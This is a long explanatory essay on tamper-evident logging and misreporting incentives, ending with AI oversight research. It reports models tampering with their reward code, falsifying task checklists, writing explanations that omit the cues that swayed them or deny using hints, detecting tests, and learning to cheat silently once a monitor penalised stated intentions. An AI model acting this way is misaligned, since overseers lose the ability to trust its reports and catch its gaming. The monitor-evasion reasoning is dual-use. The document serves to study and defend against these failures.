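Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each of these layers adds. Their program records the actions of AI agents in a hash chain, gathers every hundred events into a Merkle tree, and links the trees' roots. It can also publish the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that serves the same purpose as Haber and Stornetta's newspaper.

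The team generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its last two events. They then checked which versions of the recorder exposed the tampering. Each cell gives the number of positions, out of ten, at which the check found it.

| Change | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
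| Edited event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Events out of order | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forked log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The checks raised no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only when they affected the final event, because no later event holds its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues report this as a 90 per cent detection rate, but an intruder would not choose a position at random, and one who changed only the last event would escape detection every time.

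Adding trees closed that gap because the recorder had already saved a root covering the last event. The 10,000 events divided exactly into batches of a hundred, but a log that is still running will usually have recent events that don't yet belong to a finished tree. The test also depended on the checker having good evidence to compare with, and the team acknowledge that catching a log cut short after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

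Each branch of a fork was internally consistent, so forks passed every check until the team compared them with the published roots. The projected cost of publishing was $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network built on the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, a batch of a hundred leaves up to 100 seconds of events unpublished. Batches of ten reduce that to 10 seconds but raise the projected cost on the secondary network to $22.95.

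The recorder isn't designed to record every action. An action that bypasses it leaves no entry to chain or publish, and researchers have formally proved that seals cannot show that a log is complete.

### Entries that were false from the start

None of these methods helps with an entry that was already false when the program wrote it, as Dai and colleagues' experiment with aider showed. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which John Kelsey wrote, about his own work with Schneier, that cryptographic audit logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs ...". Signatures have the same limit. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that anyone who holds the signing key in NovaFabric can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

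PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, is for networks of machines that may not trust one another. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and attaches a signed hash of that log to every message it sends. Recipients pass these hashes on to the sender's witnesses, which can then detect a shortened or forked log.

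The witnesses also replay the log, feeding the recorded incoming messages to their own copy of the program and comparing what it sends with what the machine sent. Suppose a machine keeps an account and logs deposits of 30 and 10, then reports a balance of 30. The witness's copy reports 40, and the signed log is evidence that any third party can check. The machine can't leave the second deposit out of the log without being caught, because it had to acknowledge the message and the sender has the signed acknowledgement.

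Replay requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so a witness that reran an agent's model could get a different answer even if the original run was honest. NovaFabric has a replay mode that uses the model's stored answers. In tests, it made no live calls to a model in any of ten scenarios. However, only two of ten workloads with tools ran to the end, because it did not yet substitute the tools' stored responses. This kind of replay can check what the surrounding software did with the model's answers, but it can't check the answers themselves.

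Like the Byzantine methods, PeerReview can't correct a machine's false report of something only that machine observed, such as the temperature at its own sensor.

It would catch a backup job that departed from its program, for example by logging success when the correct code would have logged a failure, but it would miss version B, which writes its success line as soon as the upload begins. This is because a witness running the same code would produce the same line.

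## What happens to reports when the reporter is judged by them

Version B of the backup job spread because head office counted success lines. No seal or witness can remove the incentive to write them. In the 1970s, economists and social scientists found the same problem in the figures that governments used to set policy.

Central banks found that certain measures of the money supply helped to predict how the economy would behave, and several of them adopted targets for those measures. The predictions then got worse. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England at the time, recalls that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of the decline, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he made a throwaway joke that any statistical regularity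 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

A report can become less informative without anyone misreporting anything. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, savers may move their money into another kind that the official measure leaves out, and go on spending as before. The published figure is still accurate, but it no longer indicates spending as it used to.

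The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, paid more attention to the people who supply the figures. He proposed two laws: the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, for example, the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything until shortly before he wrote.

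His police example is closer to a log. Some cities judged their police departments by the share of recorded crimes they solved. Officers could improve that share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, and this was hard to catch because nobody else kept a record of complaints. A burglar could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. The police files were therefore missing some complaints and probably contained some false confessions.

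### A reporter with something to gain

A small model shows how far a report moves from the truth under this kind of pressure, and how much of the truth a reader can recover. Let x be the true value of something, such as a score for the quality of a piece of work, and let r be the value that the reporter gives. The reporter gains w for every point it reports. It also pays a cost for misreporting, which grows with the square of the exaggeration at a rate set by c. It chooses r to maximise

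w·r − (c/2)(r − x)².

One more point in the report always brings in w. The cost of that extra point is c(r − x), which is zero for a truthful report and rises as the exaggeration grows. The reporter stops where the two are equal:

w = c(r − x), so r = x + w/c.

The reporter exaggerates by w/c, whatever the true value is. With w = 4 and c = 4, it adds one point, so a true 11 is reported as 12. With w = 4 and c = 1, it adds four points, so a true 8 is also reported as 12.

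A reader who knows both w and c can subtract the exaggeration and recover x exactly. The exaggeration then doesn't change what the reader learns, but the reporter would still lose credit by stopping. If the reader expects one extra point, a reporter who reports a true 11 as 11 will get credit for only 10.

Suppose the reader knows that w is 4 but not whether c is 1 or 4. A report of 12 could then mean a true value of 8 or 11. If both are equally likely, the best guess is 9.5, which is wrong by 1.5 either way. But as long as the same reporter faces the same w and c, a rise from 12 to 14 is still a real rise of two points, though comparisons between reporters are much less reliable.

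Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia published a fuller version of this model in 2000, about company managers who report earnings to investors. Investors cannot see exactly what a manager is trying to achieve and so, as Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, puts it in lecture slides on the model, they cannot perfectly adjust for the bias. They respond by giving the report less weight. Suppose true values have a variance of 9, and the exaggeration is one point or four with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 2.25. The best straight-line estimate of x then rises by only

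9 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.8

of a point for each extra point in the report. It would rise by a full point if readers knew c. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, this weight falls as investors become less certain of the manager's aims, and also as misreporting gets cheaper for the manager.

*How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) describes how exaggeration can increase when readers learn more about a reporter's motives. Investors who better understand a manager's incentives react more strongly to the report, so the manager gains more from each added point and exaggerates more. When investors instead learn more about the company itself, from analysts, the press or the accounts of similar firms, they rely less on the manager's report and the manager exaggerates less. An independent record therefore gives readers another source and also lowers w, the weight they put on the report, which reduces the reporter's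 incentive to exaggerate.

### Accurate readings from Volkswagen's diesels

The model's reporter misstates x. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests without a false reading of their exhaust.

According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. When the people involved realised that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, they decided to cheat the tests with software. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the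 Justice Department, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, and it admitted in its plea agreement that the government's statement of facts was true.

The test readings were accurate but unrepresentative. The engine ran cleanly during the test, so a hash chain over the results would have verified, and a second laboratory following the same procedure would have got much the same numbers. An instrument outside the car measured the exhaust, so in that sense the usual remedy, an independent record, was already in place. An unrepresentative reading is harder to expose than a false one, because somebody has to measure under different conditions rather than repeat the same test.

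The cars were caught this way. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014 an independent analysis by West Virginia University researchers, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions about the cars' emissions in use. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists model years from 2009 to 2015, so the deception had lasted through several rounds of official testing.

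Volkswagen also destroyed documents about the scheme. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* lists this as a separate conviction, for obstruction of justice.

Phone makers also sold products that recognised a test, for much smaller gains. Reviewers compare phones using benchmarks, standard programs that measure speed. *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) includes a table of 13 phones and tablets and seven benchmarks. Eight of the devices recognised at least one benchmark and immediately ran the processor at its top speed. To measure the effect, Shimpi and Klug ran the same workloads under names that the devices did not recognise. Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 scored 4.4 per cent higher on one processor test when it recognised the program, although part of that gap came from differences in how the two versions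 of the test were built. On a graphics test the gain was between 3 and 10 per cent.

The scores were again accurate, since the phone did run at that speed during the test. On one benchmark all the leading phones seemed to use the trick, so it gave none of them an advantage over the others. Shimpi and Klug still thought it almost impossible to get any one company to stop first.

They had reported an earlier case that July and expected manufacturers either to stop the practice or to hide it better. By October, manufacturers seemed to be hiding it better. The testers were renaming all their benchmarks, but predicted that future phones would recognise a test by what it did rather than by its name. (Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, which casts the same doubt on their results.) Kishonti, which made a graphics benchmark, was in an awkward position because the phone makers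 paid it licensing fees.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of factories with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking the required samples properly would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. This suggests that auditors weren't taking all the samples.

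In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so auditors no longer lost business by reporting bad news. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

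The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the trial the colleges also checked a sample of them without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93 per cent of the plants as within the legal limit, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. They were needed to rule out the possibility that plants had cleaned up exactly as far as the law required, which would also have produced crowding just below the limit.

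Across all the air and water pollutants, the estimates at the end of the second year were as follows.

| Readings within the limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

These figures give a rough estimate of how informative an auditor's pass was, assuming that the back-checks were correct and, generously, that auditors never failed a reading that should have passed. Under the old system, 55.7 out of 84.5 reported passes were correct, or 66 per cent. Someone who had not seen the report could already have put the chance that a reading should pass at 56 per cent. Under the new system, up to 92 per cent of reported passes were correct, compared with a 62 per cent chance without the report.

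Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors are unlikely to explain the result. But the new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, while back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent when a plant was up to one and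 a half times over it, so accurately reporting a small excess carried little risk.

### When misreporting pays

The same calculation applies to the auditor. Write G for what a false report gains, p for the chance that someone audits it and F for the penalty if they do. For a reporter who cares only about the average result, misreporting pays when

G > p·F.

If a plant would pay 10,000 rupees for a false report and back-checks cover one report in five, the penalty has to exceed 50,000 rupees to make the offer unattractive. With checks on one in twenty, it has to exceed 200,000. The average fee in the trial, 45,000 rupees per audit, was below both figures, so deterring an auditor from accepting would probably have required the threat of losing future work as well. Repeated falsification is more likely to be caught. At the one-in-five rate, someone who falsifies ten reports has about an 11 per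 cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every back-check.

If the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, c in the earlier model is the chance of a check times the severity of the penalty. With a severity of 20, checking one report in twenty gives c = 1 and an exaggeration of four points, while checking one in five gives c = 4 and an exaggeration of one point. The reader could not tell an 8 from an 11 earlier because either of these cases was possible. A published checking rate would have shown which one applied, and in Gujarat the 20 per cent rate was public.

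All this assumes that a check always exposes a false report. If it exposes only half of them, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter equally well. The typical back-check came ten days after the auditor's visit, and pollution varies from day to day, so a single difference between the two readings is weak evidence of a false report. The trial's bonus formula therefore averaged the differences over nine pollutants. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run more cleanly that day, much as Volkswagen's cars did when tested. The back-checks were unannounced, which avoided this problem.

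Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The pay probably mattered, though nobody had randomised that step. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors were not assigned at random. The trial lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

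### From choice to selection

Auditors and engineers can work out beforehand what a false report will earn them. A system in training doesn't have to. Suppose it begins with truthful reports, and each round of training changes its exaggeration b by half of the amount that the score favours:

new b = b + ½(w − c·b).

With w = 4 and c = 1, the exaggeration b goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches w/c = 4, which a calculating reporter would have picked at once. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws also apply here because neither depends on anyone intending to deceive.

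The threat of prison can deter a manager who has never been punished, but simple training of this kind changes a model's behaviour only through penalties that entered the score. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 both carry an average loss of 10 points, so a reporter who calculates the average loss treats them alike. But in a hundred training runs there is a 37 per cent chance that the rarer check never happens, in which case training would have favoured misreporting throughout. Frequent checks with modest penalties therefore look safer, at least when training is short. However, a model that can reason about its situation might, like the manager, respond to a penalty it has only read about.

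Random back-checks should also work on a trained system if it can't tell which reports someone will check. If the checked cases look different, training can favour accurate reports there and flattering ones elsewhere, which would have the same effect as Volkswagen's software without an engineer having to write it. Back-checks also let a reader correct for bias without knowing w or c. If reports in a random sample exceed the truth by four points on average, the reader can subtract four from the rest until someone retrains the system.

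A model does not hire its grader, so the question of who pays the auditor has no exact counterpart here. The developer usually chooses both the model and the grader. A developer that tries several graders and keeps the one that gives its models the best marks has recreated the audit market in Gujarat, even if every grader was built in good faith.

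## First tests in machine learning, 2021 to 2024

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because an engineering college could sample the smoke itself. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered a harder case, in which an AI system understands the effects of its actions better than anyone who might check them.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, and a component called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each one. People judge the forecast pictures, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out a sequence that scores well. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the picture. A sequence that keeps the diamond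 safe therefore gets the same score as one that loses it while the camera still shows it on its pedestal.

To forecast that misleading picture, the predictor must have internally represented that something would happen to the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

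At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in the room, for example, the translator searches those points for a diamond. A "human simulator" infers what a person watching the forecast video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people are right about the diamond, as they are in every training case. They differ only when the video would fool people, and nobody can supply correct labels for those cases.

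If all the human labels in the training data are correct, both reporters match every label, so training does not favour the translator. If people mislabel 10 cases in 1,000, the translator disagrees with 10 labels, while the simulator copies the mistakes and disagrees with none. Human error therefore favours the simulator, and a person who has seen the video learns nothing new from its answers.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

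More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors. But they worry that a capable enough system could defeat all the sensors, and that people would have to keep adding more to guard against their own AI.

They also looked for better training labels. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the case with what had happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would answer wrongly in such cases, but one that imitated an extremely thorough viewer could answer correctly and still miss tampering that depended on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a model might acquire the knowledge through ordinary training with far fewer resources than it would take to explain it to people. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but it might contain nothing that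 corresponds to a diamond.

The remaining option is to penalise some property P of the reporter itself, so that training minimises

L(r) + λP(r),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since L is the same for both reporters when the labels are correct, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The difficulty is finding a property that always counts against the simulator.

| Property to penalise | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
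|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs | Translating from a very large, unfamiliar predictor may be more complex still |
| Computing time | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may be quick if the training cases are easy |
| Reliance on late steps in the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it produces the picture | It may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
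| Compatibility with many predictors | A simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator could check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency between cases | A simulator treats each case separately | A simulator could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can make |

In the third counterexample, a thief has already ensured that the camera will show nothing wrong, but will take the diamond only if there is no risk of being caught. At this point the predictor can determine what viewers will believe, but not yet whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter trained to answer early can save computation by answering "safe".

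Christiano and colleagues saw some promise in penalising computing time and inconsistency, because they could not rule out that some set of training cases would make simulation require too much computation. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

ARC then offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 in total. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90 per cent of the proposals into families and gives counterexamples to them. One proposal starts from a series of thefts that differ only slightly, the last of which is just too quick for the camera to catch. A translator would answer "stolen" throughout, while a simulator would suddenly switch to "safe", so training could penalise sudden switches. But a predictor might store its facts as sentences, where a small edit such as adding the word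 "not" can describe a very different world. The translator's answers would then also switch suddenly.

For some of the winning proposals, the only counterexamples relied on further pessimistic assumptions. For instance, ARC was unsure whether one computation that a cheating reporter would need is feasible.

### Several measurements of one event

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research (2023) turned the vault scenario into an experiment with known answers. They built four sets of cases, each with several yes-or-no measurements meant to indicate one outcome.

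| Set | Outcome in question | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in a simulated vault after a short program has run? | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents |
| Stories | Does the AI in a story reach its profit target? | An auditor's check of the bank's website, a call to the bank and a review of transactions |
| Texts | Does a passage meet the last condition on a list? | Three features of the passage after a model has rewritten it |
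| Programs | Is a program correct? | Between five and ten tests |

When every measurement indicates that the outcome occurred, the case is a real positive if it did occur and a fake positive if it did not. The detector may learn from a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements are always right, and from a larger untrusted set, for which it gets the measurements but is never told whether the outcome occurred. The researchers keep that information to score the detector.

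In each version of the diamond data, the untrusted training set had 20,000 cases, including 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones. When all three readings were good, the diamond was therefore there 80 per cent of the time. The readings disagreed in another 3,000 cases, which proved valuable.

The team first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to distinguish cases with conflicting readings from trusted cases. The idea was that conflicting readings often result from partly successful tampering, so a probe that learns to recognise such tampering may also recognise fully successful tampering. They trained another probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, guessing that tampered cases would look more unusual than genuine ones.

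For comparison, the team trained simple detectors on the trusted cases alone or on the measurements, and a further detector on the true labels to show what was achievable. They scored each method by its AUROC, which here is

P(score of a random real positive > score of a random fake positive).

A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On the diamond data, the probe trained on conflicting readings scored 0.93 and the "strangeness" probe 0.91. The paper is inconsistent about how close its methods came to the detector trained on true labels. The results section describes them all as falling well short, but the summary table lists four as coming close.

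The team also set a cutoff meant to let through 5 per cent of the fake positives. The two probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent. At 3.8 per cent, 76 of the 2,000 fakes would get through, but with an AUROC of 0.93 the cutoff must also reject some genuine cases.

Results elsewhere were weaker. The conflicting-readings probe was the best method on the stories, though its score in the summary table is far from perfect. On the texts it beat the simple detectors but did much worse than the detector that had true labels, and on the programs no method beat the simplest detectors. Roger and colleagues point out that a faulty program can pass some tests and fail others without any tampering, so conflicting test results are much weaker evidence of tampering. Several records of one event are most useful when innocent faults rarely make them disagree.

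The researchers also wrote the discrepancies into fixed data, so no system learned to avoid the detectors. They recommend testing the methods against models rewarded in training for evading them, and expect their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases.

Later in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the more general problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Roger and colleagues had argued that tampering might be easier to deal with than most cases of hidden knowledge, because failed attempts can leave traces.

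### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model's explanation of its own answer is another kind of self-report. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations with multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Models then tended to pick (A) for the next question, and wrote reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

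Chua, Rees and colleagues, including Turpin, tested nine kinds of cue in a 2024 follow-up, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They compared how often OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer with and without a cue pointing to it, because a model sometimes picks that answer anyway. A user's suggestion raised the rate by 23 percentage points. Black squares beside the right answers in the examples, and beside a wrong answer in the final question, raised it by 52 points. A flawed argument for the wrong answer raised it by 67 points.

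The team then checked by hand 1,040 answers that had followed a cue, from GPT-3.5 and from retrained versions of it. Most kinds of cue never appeared in the explanations. The user's suggestion and the flawed argument each appeared in 4 per cent of cases for GPT-3.5. Checking the logic would not have been enough either, because on a broad exam-style test, 27.2 per cent of all GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer.

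To reduce the bias, Chua and colleagues had the model answer a question without a cue, then trained it to give the same reasoning when the cue was there. They trained it only on variations of one cue, the user's suggestion, and the effect of that cue fell from 23 points to 3. The average effect of the other eight cues fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 after a similar amount of training without cues. The method makes explanations more accurate by weakening the cue's effect, but it doesn't teach the model to mention the cue. The share of answers that acknowledged following a user's suggestion fell from 4 per cent to zero after training.

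Newer models' explanations mention cues more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, make explanations less faithful.

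*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and counted 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A second scoring method gave an average of 82.6 per cent for the same answers and raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 74.8 to 94.8 per cent, so small differences between studies may reflect only differences in scoring.

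Suppose a hint influences 20 answers in 100 and models never claim an influence that wasn't there. If they acknowledge 70 per cent of the real ones, 86 answers don't mention the hint and 6 of those followed it, or about 7 per cent. At an acknowledgement rate of 7 per cent, the share among silent answers is about 19 per cent, barely below the 20 per cent a reader would have assumed without looking. (Researchers have since tested what happens when training also penalises the reasoning itself.)

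*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how these tests define failure, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A suggestion of (B) might lead a model to examine (B) more closely and find an argument that actually leads it to choose (B). Its explanation would then be true but incomplete, like a log with a missing entry. This defence doesn't cover the cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which reports that reasoning models denied seeing hints they had used in their answers.

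### From flattery to reward tampering

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues asked whether a model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to worse ones. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear. In a later task, the model could edit a checklist of research work to make unfinished items look complete. The last task, used only for testing, let the model alter the code that calculated its reward, and some models trained on the earlier tasks did so.

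These were "helpful-only" models, which had not had the usual training in honesty and harmlessness. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that had received this training. On each task, they trained the model on its attempts that scored above a threshold, then moved to the next task. In three runs of this standard method, the model never tampered with its reward. Two of the runs ended early because there weren't enough successful attempts to train on.

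McKee-Reid and colleagues then let the model see a low score, write about how to improve, and try again, up to five attempts in all. The amount of text generated for each task stayed the same. Training on these attempts led the model to tamper with its reward in two of three runs, though only very rarely. The researchers say their experiments are too small to support firm conclusions about commercial training.

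The same feedback had a much larger effect on the checklist, even without training. GPT-4o-mini never falsified it in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2 per cent of runs when it could see its score and try again. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent, in samples as small as 32 runs. None of the models tested this way tampered with its reward. Optimisation pressure can therefore act within a single conversation if the system can see a score that depends on its own record and try again.

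Some altered checklists were not deliberate deception. Both teams found that models sometimes tried to finish the remaining work, although the instructions said it was too late.

### Tests built to produce the failure

One objection to all of this work is that the researchers built the failure into the test. McKee-Reid and colleagues concede much of this, since only gaming could earn a high score in their tasks. Every example they trained on therefore contained gaming, while in realistic training probably only a small fraction would. Roger and colleagues call the diamond data, where their methods did best, their least realistic set. The program data is closest to a problem developers are likely to face, but even there the detector sees the tests in advance.

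Christiano and colleagues answer the objection more directly. Their counterexamples assume that both the predictor and the human viewer reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. They accept that real models are messier, but argue that a predictor could work this way at least some of the time. They also see no reason to expect a training method that fails in a simple case to become reliable in a complicated one. They study the worst case because a method that works on systems of about human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

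A constructed test can show that a failure is possible, but how often the failure occurs depends on how the researchers built the test. Measuring how common misreporting is requires looking at ordinary work. *RIDAR* (2026) examined AI agents doing research tasks and found an average of 17.6 apparent breaches of research integrity per run when agents carried out a whole project, and 7.2 on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks. The paper describes misreporting of the work done as largely prevalent among current research agents.

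Language models detected the breaches, and the total includes citation problems, which appeared in 76.1 per cent of the whole-project runs. The counts also don't show whether training had favoured the false reports or the agents were careless. When the same system intervened while the agents were still working, their finished projects contained fewer breaches.

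## Training against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, 2025 to 2026

An agent's reasoning sometimes shows why it made a false report, which *RIDAR*'s counts of such reports could not. For example, an agent told to repair the nightly backup job might write, before it acts, that the upload keeps failing and that it will print the success line anyway. A monitor that reads this has evidence that the success line is false and that the agent wrote it deliberately.

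For this reason, developers treat the chain of thought as a log of a model's decisions. It is an unusual log because the model writes it to reach an answer rather than to inform a reader. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can still be informative, because models sometimes have to write out their reasoning and often do so even when they don't have to.

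The need comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers. A later layer can send nothing back to an earlier one except through a token that the model writes and then reads. With L layers, a model that writes no reasoning can therefore take at most about L steps in sequence. If it first writes T tokens, the limit rises to about

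L × T.

A model with 80 layers can perform 40,000 consecutive steps by writing 500 tokens of reasoning, instead of the 80 it can perform without writing any, so a plan that needs thousands of consecutive steps has to pass through the text.

This doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language. But the incriminating part of a plan may be short enough for the model to work out without writing it down, and some harmful actions require little reasoning.

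Whether the text is reliable also depends on what training rewards. Developers of reasoning models usually score only the final answer. Making the reasoning look good doesn't raise the score, so the reasoning can contain an intention to cheat that would lower the score if it appeared in the answer. Campbell trusted the Chicago census over the vote count for a similar reason.

### A penalty for stated intentions

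In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a model's reasoning affects its score. They gave a reasoning model coding tasks on which it could score well by cheating, and had another model monitor it. The monitor caught more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. Korbak and colleagues note that models in such tests often state their plans outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Baker's team then penalised reasoning that stated an intention to cheat. The model learned to stop stating the intention but often still cheated, and the monitor could no longer reliably catch it from the reasoning.

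An example with invented scores shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt scores 4 on average, cheating scores 10, and the penalty for a flagged intention is 8. A model that cheats and says so gets 2, which is worse than being honest. A model that cheats without saying so still gets 10, the highest of the three scores.

The calculation is the same as the auditor's in Gujarat, except that the model can lower the chance of a successful check by changing what it writes. Silent cheating gains 6 points over honesty, so the monitor would have to catch more than 75 per cent (6/8) of it for training to favour honesty. A monitor that relies entirely on stated intentions catches none of it, so no penalty would be large enough to make training favour honesty.

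### Reasoning graded by accident

Baker's penalty is a form of direct pressure, in which the grader reads the reasoning. Developers may also apply direct pressure for innocent reasons, such as to shorten the reasoning or remove offensive language. But much of the public evidence on commercial models comes from cases where developers applied it by accident.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several incidents. A technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error exposed a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Opus 4 was also affected, after a miscommunication.

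OpenAI found a similar fault when it built a tool to scan its past training runs for graded reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the runs. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Its staff showed an early draft of the investigation's write-up to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

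OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They disagreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. The models' scores on a set of monitorability tests also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

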